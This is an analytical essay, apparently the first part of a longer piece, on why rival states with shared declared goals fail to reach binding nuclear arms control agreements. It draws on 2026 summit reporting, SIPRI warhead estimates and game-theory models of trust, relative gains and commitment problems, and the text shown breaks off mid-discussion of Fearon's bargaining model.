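# Why rival states with a shared goal fail to reach binding agreements: nuclear arms control and the governance of AI

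## What does it mean for rival states to share a goal?

Rival states often declare the same goal and then decline to bind themselves to it. At a summit in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, the leaders of the United States, Russia and China promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and agreed on no limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Donald Trump spoke there of reducing the number of nuclear weapons, as Kang reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, and Xi Jinping spoke of abolishing them, according to Meduza's *Xi Jinping calls for total elimination of nuclear weapons at meeting* (2026). The remarks by Vladimir Putin that Narayan quotes in *‘Russia, China, US can strengthen global stability’* are about joint responsibility for peace and Ukraine, not nuclear weapons. A statement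 Russia joined in 2022 is better evidence that it shares the goal.

Turning a declared goal into a binding agreement is a problem of global governance, the rules and institutions that constrain states even though no world government enforces them. States that might fight each other have tried for eighty years to build such rules for nuclear weapons. Governments now face a similar problem with advanced artificial intelligence.

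### Ends, limits and terms

Saying that two governments share a goal may mean only that they declare the same end, such as a world without nuclear weapons. It may mean that both would choose mutual limits over an arms race. Or it may mean that both would choose the same deal out of several with different terms.

These can come apart, and a small example shows how. State A has a large nuclear arsenal and state B a smaller one. Four outcomes are possible:

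- Safe abolition: nobody has nuclear weapons and nobody is less secure than before.
- Proportional cuts: A and B each give up the same share of their weapons.
- A cuts first: A makes deep reductions before B accepts any limit.
- No limits: the arms race goes on.

| What A and B share | A's ranking, best to worst | B's ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| The declared end only | Safe abolition; no limits; proportional cuts; A cuts first | Safe abolition; A cuts first; proportional cuts; no limits |
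| The end and a preference for limits | Safe abolition; proportional cuts; A cuts first; no limits | Safe abolition; A cuts first; proportional cuts; no limits |
| The end, the preference and the terms | Safe abolition; proportional cuts; A cuts first; no limits | Safe abolition; proportional cuts; A cuts first; no limits |

Safe abolition heads every list, so in every case both governments can call for a nuclear-free world and mean it. But nobody can deliver safe abolition this year, and what the governments do in the meantime depends on how they order the rest. If they share only the declared end, A would rather race than accept either deal, and no negotiator, however skilled, will find terms. If they also share a preference for limits, either deal would leave both better off than the race, yet each holds out for a different one. (The table leaves out a further outcome, in which one side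 keeps a deal and the other cheats. That can wreck an agreement even between states that want identical terms.)

The real governments probably do not fit neatly into any one row. In *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control*, Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2020) observed that China, Russia and the United States all express support for arms control but "disagree profoundly" about its purposes and preconditions, and traced the disagreement to each state's fears. The United States wanted to keep China from challenging it in warhead numbers. Russia wanted legally binding guarantees about American missile defences. China had not said whether measures that involve no reductions could improve its security, so it is unclear whether it was holding out for better terms or did not want limits.

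### "Undiminished security for all"

Diplomats can write a joint text that contains this kind of disagreement without mentioning it. In January 2022 the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, known as the P5) issued a statement on preventing nuclear war, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released as *Joint statement of the leaders of the five Nuclear-Weapon States* (2022). They named an "ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons with undiminished security for all", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

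The last four words cause the difficulty, because there is no common measure of security and each government judges for itself whether a given step would diminish its own. Acton and colleagues describe a Russia that considers itself weaker than NATO in conventional forces and relies on nuclear weapons to compensate. If so, undiminished security for Russia would presumably require some change in the conventional balance, or in American missile defences, before deep nuclear cuts. American officials worry about Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing force, and would read the same words as a demand for limits on those. All five states could sign because the sentence does not say whose conditions come first.

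China has said more than the others about which states should disarm first. In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper that also uses the phrase "undiminished security for all". It assigns a "special and primary" responsibility for disarmament to the states with the largest arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper*. The white paper calls on those states to create the conditions for complete disarmament by making drastic reductions in a "verifiable, irreversible, and legally binding manner", as translated in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese White Paper on Arms Control in the New Era*. Washington and Moscow endorsed "undiminished security for all" in 2022 without accepting that they must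 go first.

Observers disagree about the reason for China's position. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* describes the formula as a device Beijing has used to avoid serious talks, and reports that the Pentagon sees "no appetite" for them. But a state with a much smaller arsenal has an obvious reason to want the larger ones cut before it accepts a cap. State B would say "you first" if it were bargaining over terms, but so would a government that wanted no limits and preferred not to admit it, so the demand alone doesn't show which motive is behind it.

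The qualifier dates back to at least 2000, when members affirmed it under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The P5 repeated it after the treaty's 2010 review conference and again in a joint statement that the UK government published. It has not required any of them to say which reductions they would accept.

### Anarchy, binding agreements and deterrence

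Scholars of international relations use the word anarchy for the absence of any authority above states. Under anarchy, states still trade, sign treaties and mostly keep them. But no one can make the United States or China honour a treaty in the way that a court can order a company to pay for breaking a contract and officials can seize its property. The United Nations Security Council comes closest, but each of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto action against itself.

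A binding agreement is a commitment with specified obligations that states accept as legally obligatory. The Shenzhen declaration meets neither condition, and The Korea Times reported Putin's remark that it would not force countries to comply. The disarmament clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is legally binding but vague. It obliges members only to "pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures", and the Chatham House paper *Disarmament as Politics* counts it among the most contested treaty provisions in international politics. A politically binding agreement can specify numbers and dates, but it rests on the governments' word alone. Acton and colleagues proposed five such agreements, including one on advance notice of missile tests, and hoped that they might lead to legal commitments. They conceded that Russia is sceptical of politically binding agreements.

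If a state violates a legally binding agreement, other states can point to a defined breach and often have a recognised ground for suspending their own obligations. There is no police force to enforce the agreement. How much the legal consequences deter a government from cheating depends on what it stands to lose.

Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, testing or use of weapons. Acton and colleagues use an older, broader sense, covering all military cooperation between potential enemies that makes both safer, such as a telephone call before a missile test. Disarmament is the reduction of a class of weapons toward zero. The two overlap, but either can occur without the other. A treaty that set a ceiling above present arsenals would limit weapons without reducing them, and a state can dismantle weapons without asking anything of its rivals.

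Governments that call for abolition keep their nuclear weapons mainly for deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. For deterrence to work, a state needs enough weapons that would survive a surprise strike and could still reach their targets, which strategists call a second-strike capability. A government can therefore sincerely dislike nuclear weapons and still reject a particular limit because it believes the remaining force would be too easy to destroy or too small to get past the other side's defences.

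### The arsenals in 2026

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sorts warheads by how close they are to use. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Stored warheads would need some preparation before use, such as installing components. Deployed and stored warheads together make up the military stockpile, the weapons that armed forces could use. The total inventory also includes retired warheads, which have left the stockpile but have not yet been dismantled.

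Estimates by Kristensen and Korda for January 2026 (a dash stands for none, a negligible number or no available figure):

| State | Deployed | Stored | Military stockpile | Retired | Total inventory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
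| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | – | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 | – | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

These figures are less exact than they look. In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600, some 200 above the SIPRI estimate. The figure of 34 deployed Chinese warheads rests partly on private statements by American officials. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2025, since updated by the Federation of American Scientists) gives the same world totals for 2026, but largely the same people made both sets of estimates, so the match does not independently confirm them. Governments are also disclosing less. Britain stopped publishing its numbers in 2021 and France in 2026. In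 2023 Russia and the United States stopped exchanging the data on deployed warheads and launchers required by New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces. The treaty expired in February 2026.

Even the goal of "fewer nuclear weapons" is ambiguous. Between January 2025 and January 2026, the world's total inventory fell by 54 warheads because Russia and the United States kept dismantling retired ones. Over the same year, military stockpiles, the warheads that armed forces have ready for use, rose by 131. Russia accounts for 91 of the 131, but Kristensen and Korda attribute the Russian change largely to their own reassessment. The remaining 40 belong to China, India and North Korea. The total inventory has fallen a great deal since its peak of about 70,300 warheads in 1986, though Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of that fall happened in the 1990s.

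The table also shows why it is so hard to agree on the terms of a mutual limit, which can take very different forms. The American stockpile is about six times the Chinese one. If both states cut by a quarter, the United States would keep 2,775 warheads and China 465, and the ratio would stay the same. If both accepted a ceiling of 1,000, the United States would have to give up 2,700 while China could add 380. A limit on deployed warheads alone would be different again, because the American lead there is roughly fifty to one.

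### What a declaration is evidence of

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a government would accept limits, and hears it declare for a nuclear-free world. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the government is willing should change by a factor equal to

P(declares | willing) ÷ P(declares | unwilling).

The denominator of that fraction is high for a general declaration, because an unwilling government loses almost nothing by signing a text that names no number, date or inspector, and would attract criticism by refusing. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 per cent of willing governments would sign such a statement and 90 per cent of unwilling ones would too. The factor is then about 1.06, and an observer who began with a 20 per cent belief in the government's willingness should end at 21 per cent. For consent to a specific ceiling with foreign inspectors, the figures might be half of willing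 governments and one in twenty unwilling ones. The factor would then be ten, and the same observer should move from 20 per cent to about 71 per cent.

The record since 2010 fits a factor close to one. The P5 have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters throughout that time, but it has produced no tangible results on arms control or disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states continued to modernise their arsenals in 2025. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that these states appear to plan to keep large arsenals indefinitely.

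When nearly every state declares a shared goal, an observer may learn slightly more from silence than from a declaration. The Shenzhen declaration repeated the 2022 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but the Arms Control Association judges the earlier statement stronger on disarmament. The difference could reflect weaker interest in abolition, or just that three governments had to agree quickly on a short text.

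Building new missiles does not prove that a government is unwilling to accept limits, either. A government that would gladly accept mutual limits may still build while its rival is free to do so, and outsiders cannot tell its silos from those of a government that wants to win the arms race.

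## Why do states arm when both would prefer restraint?

Suppose states A and B no longer disagree about terms and would both accept the same limit on their weapons. Each must now decide whether to arm without seeing what the other has decided. They may still end up in an arms race, depending on how each ranks the possible outcomes and how likely each thinks the other is to hold back.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the assurance game

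Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this situation. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

The Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The assurance game, also called the stag hunt:

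| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma swaps the 3 and the 4 and keeps the other payoffs the same, so each state most prefers to be the only one armed. A therefore does better by arming whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B arms. B reasons the same way, so both arm and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each.

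In the assurance game, a state likes mutual restraint best. It would arm only if it expected the other to arm, because arming would then yield 2 and restraint 0. The two games therefore differ in their assumption about motive, namely whether a government would rather have a one-sided advantage or have neither side hold the weapons.

In Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, a group of hunters can catch a stag if all of them stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies the story to disarmament. All the hunters would prefer to catch the stag, but a hunter will chase the rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay, and if he voices his doubts, he gives them a reason to leave too.

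Governments do not always notice which game they are in. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about a proposed railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson reasoned that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it built alone, and Russia an offensive one if it built alone. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be wasted. He favoured building. Jervis points out that Nicholson never considered that neither side might build, and without that outcome the two games look identical.

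### How much trust restraint requires

Let p be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will restrain itself. In the assurance game, A's two options are worth

restraint: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

arming: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

Restraint is at least as good for A as arming when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3, where p is the probability A assigns to B's restraint. A government that prefers mutual restraint will therefore still arm if it puts that probability at 60 per cent. Even if A is certain that B wants restraint, A should arm if it expects B to arm out of distrust.

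Suppose that restraining alone leaves A much worse off, with a payoff of −4 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 4p − 4(1 − p) = 8p − 4, and the threshold rises to 6/7, or about 86 per cent. It rises because being wrong about the other government is now more dangerous, even though neither government has become more aggressive.

Jervis thinks that this fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe, more than anything else does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch trouble on the Continent and wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not wait, and claimed a right to intervene in its neighbours' internal affairs. Americans were similarly divided over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States would be safe even if the Soviet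 Union took the lead for a while, whereas supporters believed that a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

The other payoffs matter too. The general formula for the threshold is

(mutual arming − restraining alone) ÷ [(mutual arming − restraining alone) + (mutual restraint − arming alone)],

and changing one payoff at a time gives the following results.

| Change from the original assurance game | Chance of the other's restraint needed |
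|---|---:|
| None | 2/3 |
| Restraining alone is worth −4 instead of 0 | 6/7 |
| Mutual arming is worth 1 instead of 2 | 1/2 |
| Arming alone is worth 2 instead of 3 | 1/2 |
| Mutual restraint is worth 5 instead of 4 | 1/2 |

Jervis warns that the prospect of a worse arms race makes restraint more likely only up to a point. If arming together becomes worse for each state than being the only one to hold back, the states are playing what game theorists call Chicken. Each then tries to convince the other that it will arm regardless, so that the other has to give way.

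Misreading a rival's motives also makes restraint less likely. In 1949, Senator Tom Connally asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether any country without aggressive plans had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson said none did and recalled the biblical line that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty proved Soviet guilt, even if the Soviet government was simply frightened. Jervis also describes the opposite mistake. In the 1930s British leaders, anxious not to repeat 1914, treated Hitler as the insecure leader of a country with limited grievances.

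### Whether attack is easier than defence

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends largely on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether an observer can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. In the assurance game, this lowers the payoff from restraining alone, because an unprepared state may lose before it can recover. It can also raise the payoff from arming alone. If that payoff rose above 4, the game would become a Prisoner's Dilemma even though neither state had changed its aims, so the difference between the two games does not depend only on motive.

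Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter as much as the facts. Bismarck's short, decisive wars had persuaded European governments that the attacker would win quickly. Before 1914 they recruited allies in advance, matched each other's military budgets and, once war looked likely, rushed to mobilise first. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Had the armies known this beforehand, Jervis suggests, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. He concedes that his theory cannot easily explain why the same governments, with the same beliefs, had avoided war in several earlier crises.

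Telling offensive weapons from defensive ones is harder. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis agrees that no clean line separates the two, but he thinks there are clear cases of each. A fort is defensive because it cannot cross a border. Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbours', which would have slowed an invader's supply trains, and Russia's own if it attacked.

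When defensive weapons can be distinguished from offensive ones, a state that wants only safety can buy weapons that don't threaten its rivals, and they can infer something about its intentions from what it buys. The two sides can also ban the weapons most useful for attack. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's fleet was too small to win far from home, and an American fleet would have had to cross the ocean without protected bases to attack Japan. Jervis notes that such treaties have been rare.

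He combined the two variables into four situations and gave a nuclear example of each.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Arms races and pressure to strike first. Example: vulnerable land-based missiles with several warheads each | A security dilemma that careful states can manage. Example: well-protected land-based missiles with one warhead each |
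| **Weapons can be told apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Example: missiles on submarines that the other side can hunt down | The safest case. Example: missiles on submarines that the other side cannot find |

Putting more warheads on each missile can give both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be sure of destroying it. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would use up its whole force to destroy half of the other side's. With ten warheads per missile, it could aim at all 100 silos using 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve.

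Under nuclear deterrence, missile defences also count as offensive, because a state that could shield its cities could attack without fearing retaliation. Russia demands guarantees about American missile defences for this reason, which applies even if the United States wants only protection.

Jervis viewed submarines favourably because their missiles cannot destroy other submarines and, in 1978, were probably not accurate enough to hit many military targets. The first reason still holds, but submarine missiles have since become accurate enough to threaten hardened silos. Jervis also recognised that leaders who believe larger numbers bring political advantage will match a rival's weapons even when their own can survive an attack.

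### Trust and costly signals

In practice, a government does not know whether its rival has the payoffs of the assurance game or the Prisoner's Dilemma. The political scientist Andrew Kydd based a model of the security dilemma on that uncertainty. He calls states trustworthy if they would return cooperation and untrustworthy if they would exploit it.

Suppose A and B are both trustworthy, but each sees only a 60 per cent chance that the other is. An untrustworthy state always arms, so each puts the chance of the other's restraint at no more than 60 per cent. That is below the threshold of two-thirds, so both arm. If 60 per cent of states are trustworthy, then in 36 per cent of randomly matched pairs, two governments that both wanted restraint will race each other.

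A general declaration barely changes such beliefs, so a useful signal has to involve a sacrifice, and a larger one for an untrustworthy state than for a trustworthy one. Suppose a government could scrap part of an invasion force. If this persuades the rival to hold back, either type of state gains 2. A trustworthy state moves from mutual arming (2) to mutual restraint (4), and an untrustworthy one moves from mutual arming (2) to being the only one armed (4). Suppose also that the trustworthy state loses 1 by scrapping the force, because it gives up some insurance, and the untrustworthy state loses 3, because it was planning to use the force. Only the trustworthy state gains more than it loses, so only it will go ahead.

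Real signals are noisier. If 80 per cent of trustworthy states and 20 per cent of untrustworthy ones would make the gesture, a rival that was 60 per cent confident that a state was trustworthy should become about 86 per cent confident (exactly 6/7) after seeing it. That is enough for restraint even where the payoff from being exploited is −4.

In Kydd's model, trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. This can fail when a state is in real danger. If scrapping the force reduced the trustworthy state's payoff by more than 2, it would keep the force, as an untrustworthy state would, and its rival could not tell which kind of state it was. States in real danger may therefore be the least able to reassure each other, even though they most need to.

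Kydd applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe without waiting for the West to do the same. NATO would have had to fight such divisions if the Soviet Union had invaded Western Europe, so the announcement was hard to dismiss as talk.

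Laboratory experiments by Yoder and Haynes (2020) also strongly support the direction of the effects that Kydd's model implies. The experiments addressed a dispute between scholars who think that peaceful states must assume the worst about each other and scholars who think that such states can find credible signals that they are still willing to send. The experiments can show that people respond to incentives roughly as Kydd supposed, but not how much risk a president would accept, because participants' choices don't endanger a country.

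### When a rival gains more

So far each state has cared only about what an outcome is worth to itself. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, objected that states also care about what their rivals get. He was answering neoliberal institutionalists, who accept that anarchy makes cooperation difficult but think international institutions can help states achieve it. In Grieco's view, a state's basic aim in any relationship is "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities" (quoted in Lieshout). Because a partner may later become an enemy, a state may turn down a deal that would benefit it if the partner would benefit more.

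Grieco put this as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

A deal is worth V − k(W − V) to a state, where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is how strongly the state minds its partner gaining more. If a deal gives A 3 and B 5, it is worth 3 − 2k to A, and A refuses once k is above 1.5. If B gave 1 of its gain to A, both would gain 4 and A would have no objection at any value of k. Unequal gains therefore prevent a deal only if the two sides cannot adjust the split.

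Under the same formula, concern for relative gains can spoil an assurance game. Mutual restraint still gives each side 4, because there is no gap between them. But arming alone puts a state 3 ahead of its rival, so its value rises from 3 to 3 + 3k. If k is above 1/3, arming alone is worth more than mutual restraint, and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. If k is only 0.1, it remains an assurance game, but the chance that the rival will show restraint must be about 77 per cent, up from 67, before restraint is worth choosing.

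Grieco took k largely as given, but in 1991 Robert Powell asked where it comes from. He assumed that states care only about their own gains and examined when a partner's larger gain could hurt them. The answer depends on how much a state would lose by fighting. If B would lose little, it can turn its extra 2 into military strength and use it to take what A has, so A is right to refuse. If B would lose too much to contemplate war, A can keep its 3 and need not care that B has 5.

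Powell's account implies that two states with secure nuclear arsenals should be able to accept unequal gains from trade, since neither could use the difference to attack successfully. But a state would have reason to refuse a deal that helped its rival find and destroy its missiles. The account fits arms control better than a general claim that states always compare themselves with each other, because it identifies which inequalities should worry them.

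Snidal, also writing in 1991, found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but matter much less if the underlying game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, and less again with more than two competitors. If a third state, C, gets nothing from the deal that gives A 3 and B 5, A falls 2 behind B but moves 3 ahead of C. Refusing the deal would protect A's position against B, but A would give up its gain on C.

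That reasoning fits deals that create wealth better than it fits arms reductions, where the state that stays out of the agreement may be the one that gains. If A and B each scrap 2,000 warheads, neither falls behind the other, but both become weaker relative to C.

Some scholars think the debate was badly framed. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, argues that dividing any good is relative by nature, and that later benefits should be considered separately. In 1993 China and India reaffirmed a border status quo that China had largely imposed after the war of 1962. Measured against everything India claimed, India lost and China won, whatever goodwill followed. India still signed, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Grieco's claim, but Miller makes the narrower point that goodwill does not make an unequal division equal.

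### Whether caution favours arming

*The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser 1997) develops Jervis's argument that states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war. Many realists, scholars who explain world politics by anarchy and the distribution of power, have concluded that a prudent state should compete. Charles Glaser is also a realist, but he has argued that rivals will sometimes do best by cooperating, even if they care only about their own security.

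Arming is also risky, because a state may lose the race or convince a peaceful rival that it is dangerous. In the assurance game with the original payoffs, a state that sees an 80 per cent chance of its rival's restraint has an expected payoff of 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from arming, so caution favours restraint. Glaser does not claim that it always does. If the payoff for restraining alone is −4, the expected payoff from restraint at the same odds falls to 2.4, below the 2.8 from arming.

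Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argues that states must be ready for the worst because they can never be sure of each other's intentions and a mistake may be fatal. He thinks institutions reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect on what states do. Powerful states set up institutions and follow their rules when it suits them.

John Ruggie replied that American policymakers after 1945 had wanted institutions as well as power, citing their support for the United Nations, NATO and European unification, which realists of the time had opposed. Their support is good evidence that leaders thought institutions were worth building, but it does not show that the institutions later made any government act against its interests, which is what Mearsheimer doubted.

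Realists and neoliberals may be closer than they sound. In *The (Perpetually) False Promise of International Institutions*, Logan sides with Mearsheimer but accepts that institutions can make a significant difference when combined with power. Jervis, in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, suggests that the schools disagree less about how much conflict exists than about how much of it is unnecessary, given that states want to be secure. If A and B are both trustworthy and arm out of fear, an inspection agency that raised each side's confidence in the other from 60 to 70 per cent would change the outcome. But if one of them prefers to be the only one armed, accurate information will confirm that the other should arm.

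### When power is shifting

Another obstacle is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot make a credible promise because it will later have both the power and the motive to break it. This problem arises even between states that understand each other perfectly, so better information cannot help. In 1995, James Fearon gave it as one reason states fight even though fighting is wasteful and some peaceful settlement would leave both better off.

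In a numerical example, a declining state and a rising one have to divide something worth 1 in each of ten periods. If they fight, the winner takes everything for all the remaining periods, and each side loses 0.1 a period because of the conflict. The declining state would win with probability 0.7 if it fought in the first period and 0.4 if it fought later, after its rival had armed.

Fighting now is worth (0.7 − 0.1) × 10 = 6 to the declining state and (0.3 − 0.1) × 10 = 2 to the rising one. Since peace would preserve all 10, both states would prefer some deals to fighting. For instance, a promise of 0.7 a period to the declining state would give it 7 and its rival 3.

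But the rising state would not keep that promise. From the second period on it could fight and expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 a period, so it would no longer settle for 0.3. The most that the declining state can count on is everything in the first period and half of everything after that:

1 + (9 × 0.5) = 5.5.

The stronger side fights now because it expects a payoff of 6 from fighting and only 5.5 from not fighting. Powell (2006) gives the same explanation in *War as a Commitment Problem*, where the stronger side uses its power "to lock in a higher payoff while it still has the chance". A treaty would not solve the problem by itself, since no court could make the rising state keep honoring it.

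Powell (2004) showed that conflict becomes unavoidable in such models when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus that the sides save by not fighting. A slow decline would therefore make a deal possible. In the example, the declining state would accept peace if its later chance of winning were at least about 0.46.

More knowledge can even bring a war closer. In Powell's example, Britain in the late 1930s was unsure at first how much Hitler wanted. As the uncertainty cleared, British leaders became convinced that they would rather fight him than satisfy him. Powell also describes how the expense of staying armed can lead more slowly to war. If the declining state could secure its 7 but had to spend 0.15 a period on deterring its rival, peace would be worth only 5.5, and the state might prefer to fight in the hope of removing the threat for good.

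Nuclear weapons make war far more destructive. If each side's loss from conflict rises to 0.3 a period, fighting now is worth only 4 to the declining state, while the best peace is worth 7.3. This reasoning therefore can't easily explain a deliberate preventive war between two states that can both retaliate. But an arms race is much less destructive than a nuclear war, and the same logic probably applies to it. A state that expects to lose its lead has a reason to build while it is ahead, and to refuse any limit that would stop it from building while its rival caught up.

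A verified cap on arming deals with the cause directly. Suppose that the rising state accepts a ceiling that keeps the declining state's later chance of winning at 0.5 instead of 0.4. The rising state could then expect only 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a period from fighting, which leaves up to 0.6 for the declining state. The best peace becomes

1 + (9 × 0.6) = 6.4,

which is better than the 6 from fighting. The rising state gains as well. It would get at least 3.6 under the cap, against 2 if the declining state attacked. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, made the general version of this argument: with complete information, shifts in power never lead to war if states can negotiate over the sources of their power. He mentions demilitarised zones and abandoned weapons programmes as examples of states giving up future strength to avoid a fight.

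Verification is needed because a rising state would like its rival to believe it has limited its arms while it continues to build them. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Nuno Monteiro summarises his work with Alexandre Debs, which found that peace always prevails when a state's decision to invest in weapons is perfectly transparent. A state has no reason to begin a build-up if it knows its rival would see it and attack. Debs and Monteiro add that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, and rarely from economic growth. That is encouraging for arms control, because a treaty can limit missiles far more easily than economic growth.

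The monitoring does not have to be perfect. On the best terms available, the cap is worth 6.4 to the declining state if it holds and 5.5 if the other side cheats secretly, so the declining state should accept as long as the chance of undetected cheating is below about 44 per cent. On terms worth 6.1, it could tolerate a risk of only about 17 per cent. Any deal worth between 6 and 6.4 to the declining state would keep the peace, but within that range any gain for one side is a loss for the other. Inspections may also reveal things that a state has good military reasons to hide.

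## Why can states that both want a deal fail to settle its terms?

Even when a range of caps would keep the peace, as in the last example, the two states have to choose one. This is a bargaining problem, in which several deals would leave both sides better off but the sides rank them differently. In the 1980s, scholars who were hopeful about cooperation paid more attention to the enforcement problem, which arises after the states choose a deal, when each can gain for a while by breaking it.

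### Enforcing a deal by repetition

A state that cheats this year will usually have to deal with the same rival next year. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane attributed much of the cooperation in world politics to shared interests, the number of players and the shadow of the future, which is how much states value later payoffs relative to present ones. If states value later payoffs highly, the threat of retaliation can partly replace a court in enforcing agreements. Axelrod (2000) gives the example of Tit for Tat, the strategy of cooperating on the first move and then copying the other player's previous move.

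The Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section shows how this works. Mutual restraint gives each state 3 a round, cheating on a restrained rival gives 4, and mutual arming gives 2. Suppose that B responds to any cheating by arming for ever, and that A values each round at a fraction d of the round before it. Keeping the deal is at least as good for A as breaking it when

3 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 4 + 2d ÷ (1 − d), or d ≥ 1/2.

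If B needs two rounds to notice and respond, A collects the 4 twice, and the threshold for d rises to about 0.71. Oye (1985) accordingly argued in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that reciprocity requires the ability to recognise cheating and respond to it. Keohane argued that international institutions could help by spreading information and giving states more reason to expect future dealings.

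The calculation assumes that A and B have already agreed on which deal to enforce. But a treaty could set many possible ceilings, counting rules and deadlines, and the two states must first choose among them.

### Fearon's two phases

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, put the two problems into one model. A deal produces a benefit of 1 a year, of which state 1 gets z and state 2 gets 1 − z. Only two values of z are possible: x, which state 1 prefers, and y, which state 2 prefers. If x = 0.7 and y = 0.3, each state gets 0.7 under the deal it prefers and 0.3 under the other. State 1 might be a large nuclear power that wants proportional cuts, and state 2 a smaller one that wants a common ceiling.

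In the first phase, both states hold out. Each loses something every year from having no agreement (c₁ for state 1 and c₂ for state 2), and the first to give in accepts the other's deal. Game theorists call such a contest a war of attrition. The second phase is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with these yearly payoffs:

| | State 2 complies | State 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 complies** | z, 1 − z | −b, a |
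| **State 1 cheats** | a, −b | −c₁, −c₂ |

A state that cheats gains *a*, which is more than the whole yearly benefit of the deal, and the other state loses *b*, which is larger than *a*. If both cheat, they bear the same costs as they would with no agreement.

### When a deal will hold

Fearon assumes that if one state catches the other cheating, cooperation ends for good. A deal z is then enforceable if

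rΔ ≤ the smaller of ln[(a + c₁) ÷ (a − z)] and ln[(a + c₂) ÷ (a − 1 + z)].

Here r is the yearly rate at which states discount future payoffs, so a small r means a long shadow of the future. The detection lag, Δ, is the time between the start of cheating and the other side's response, and ln is the natural logarithm.

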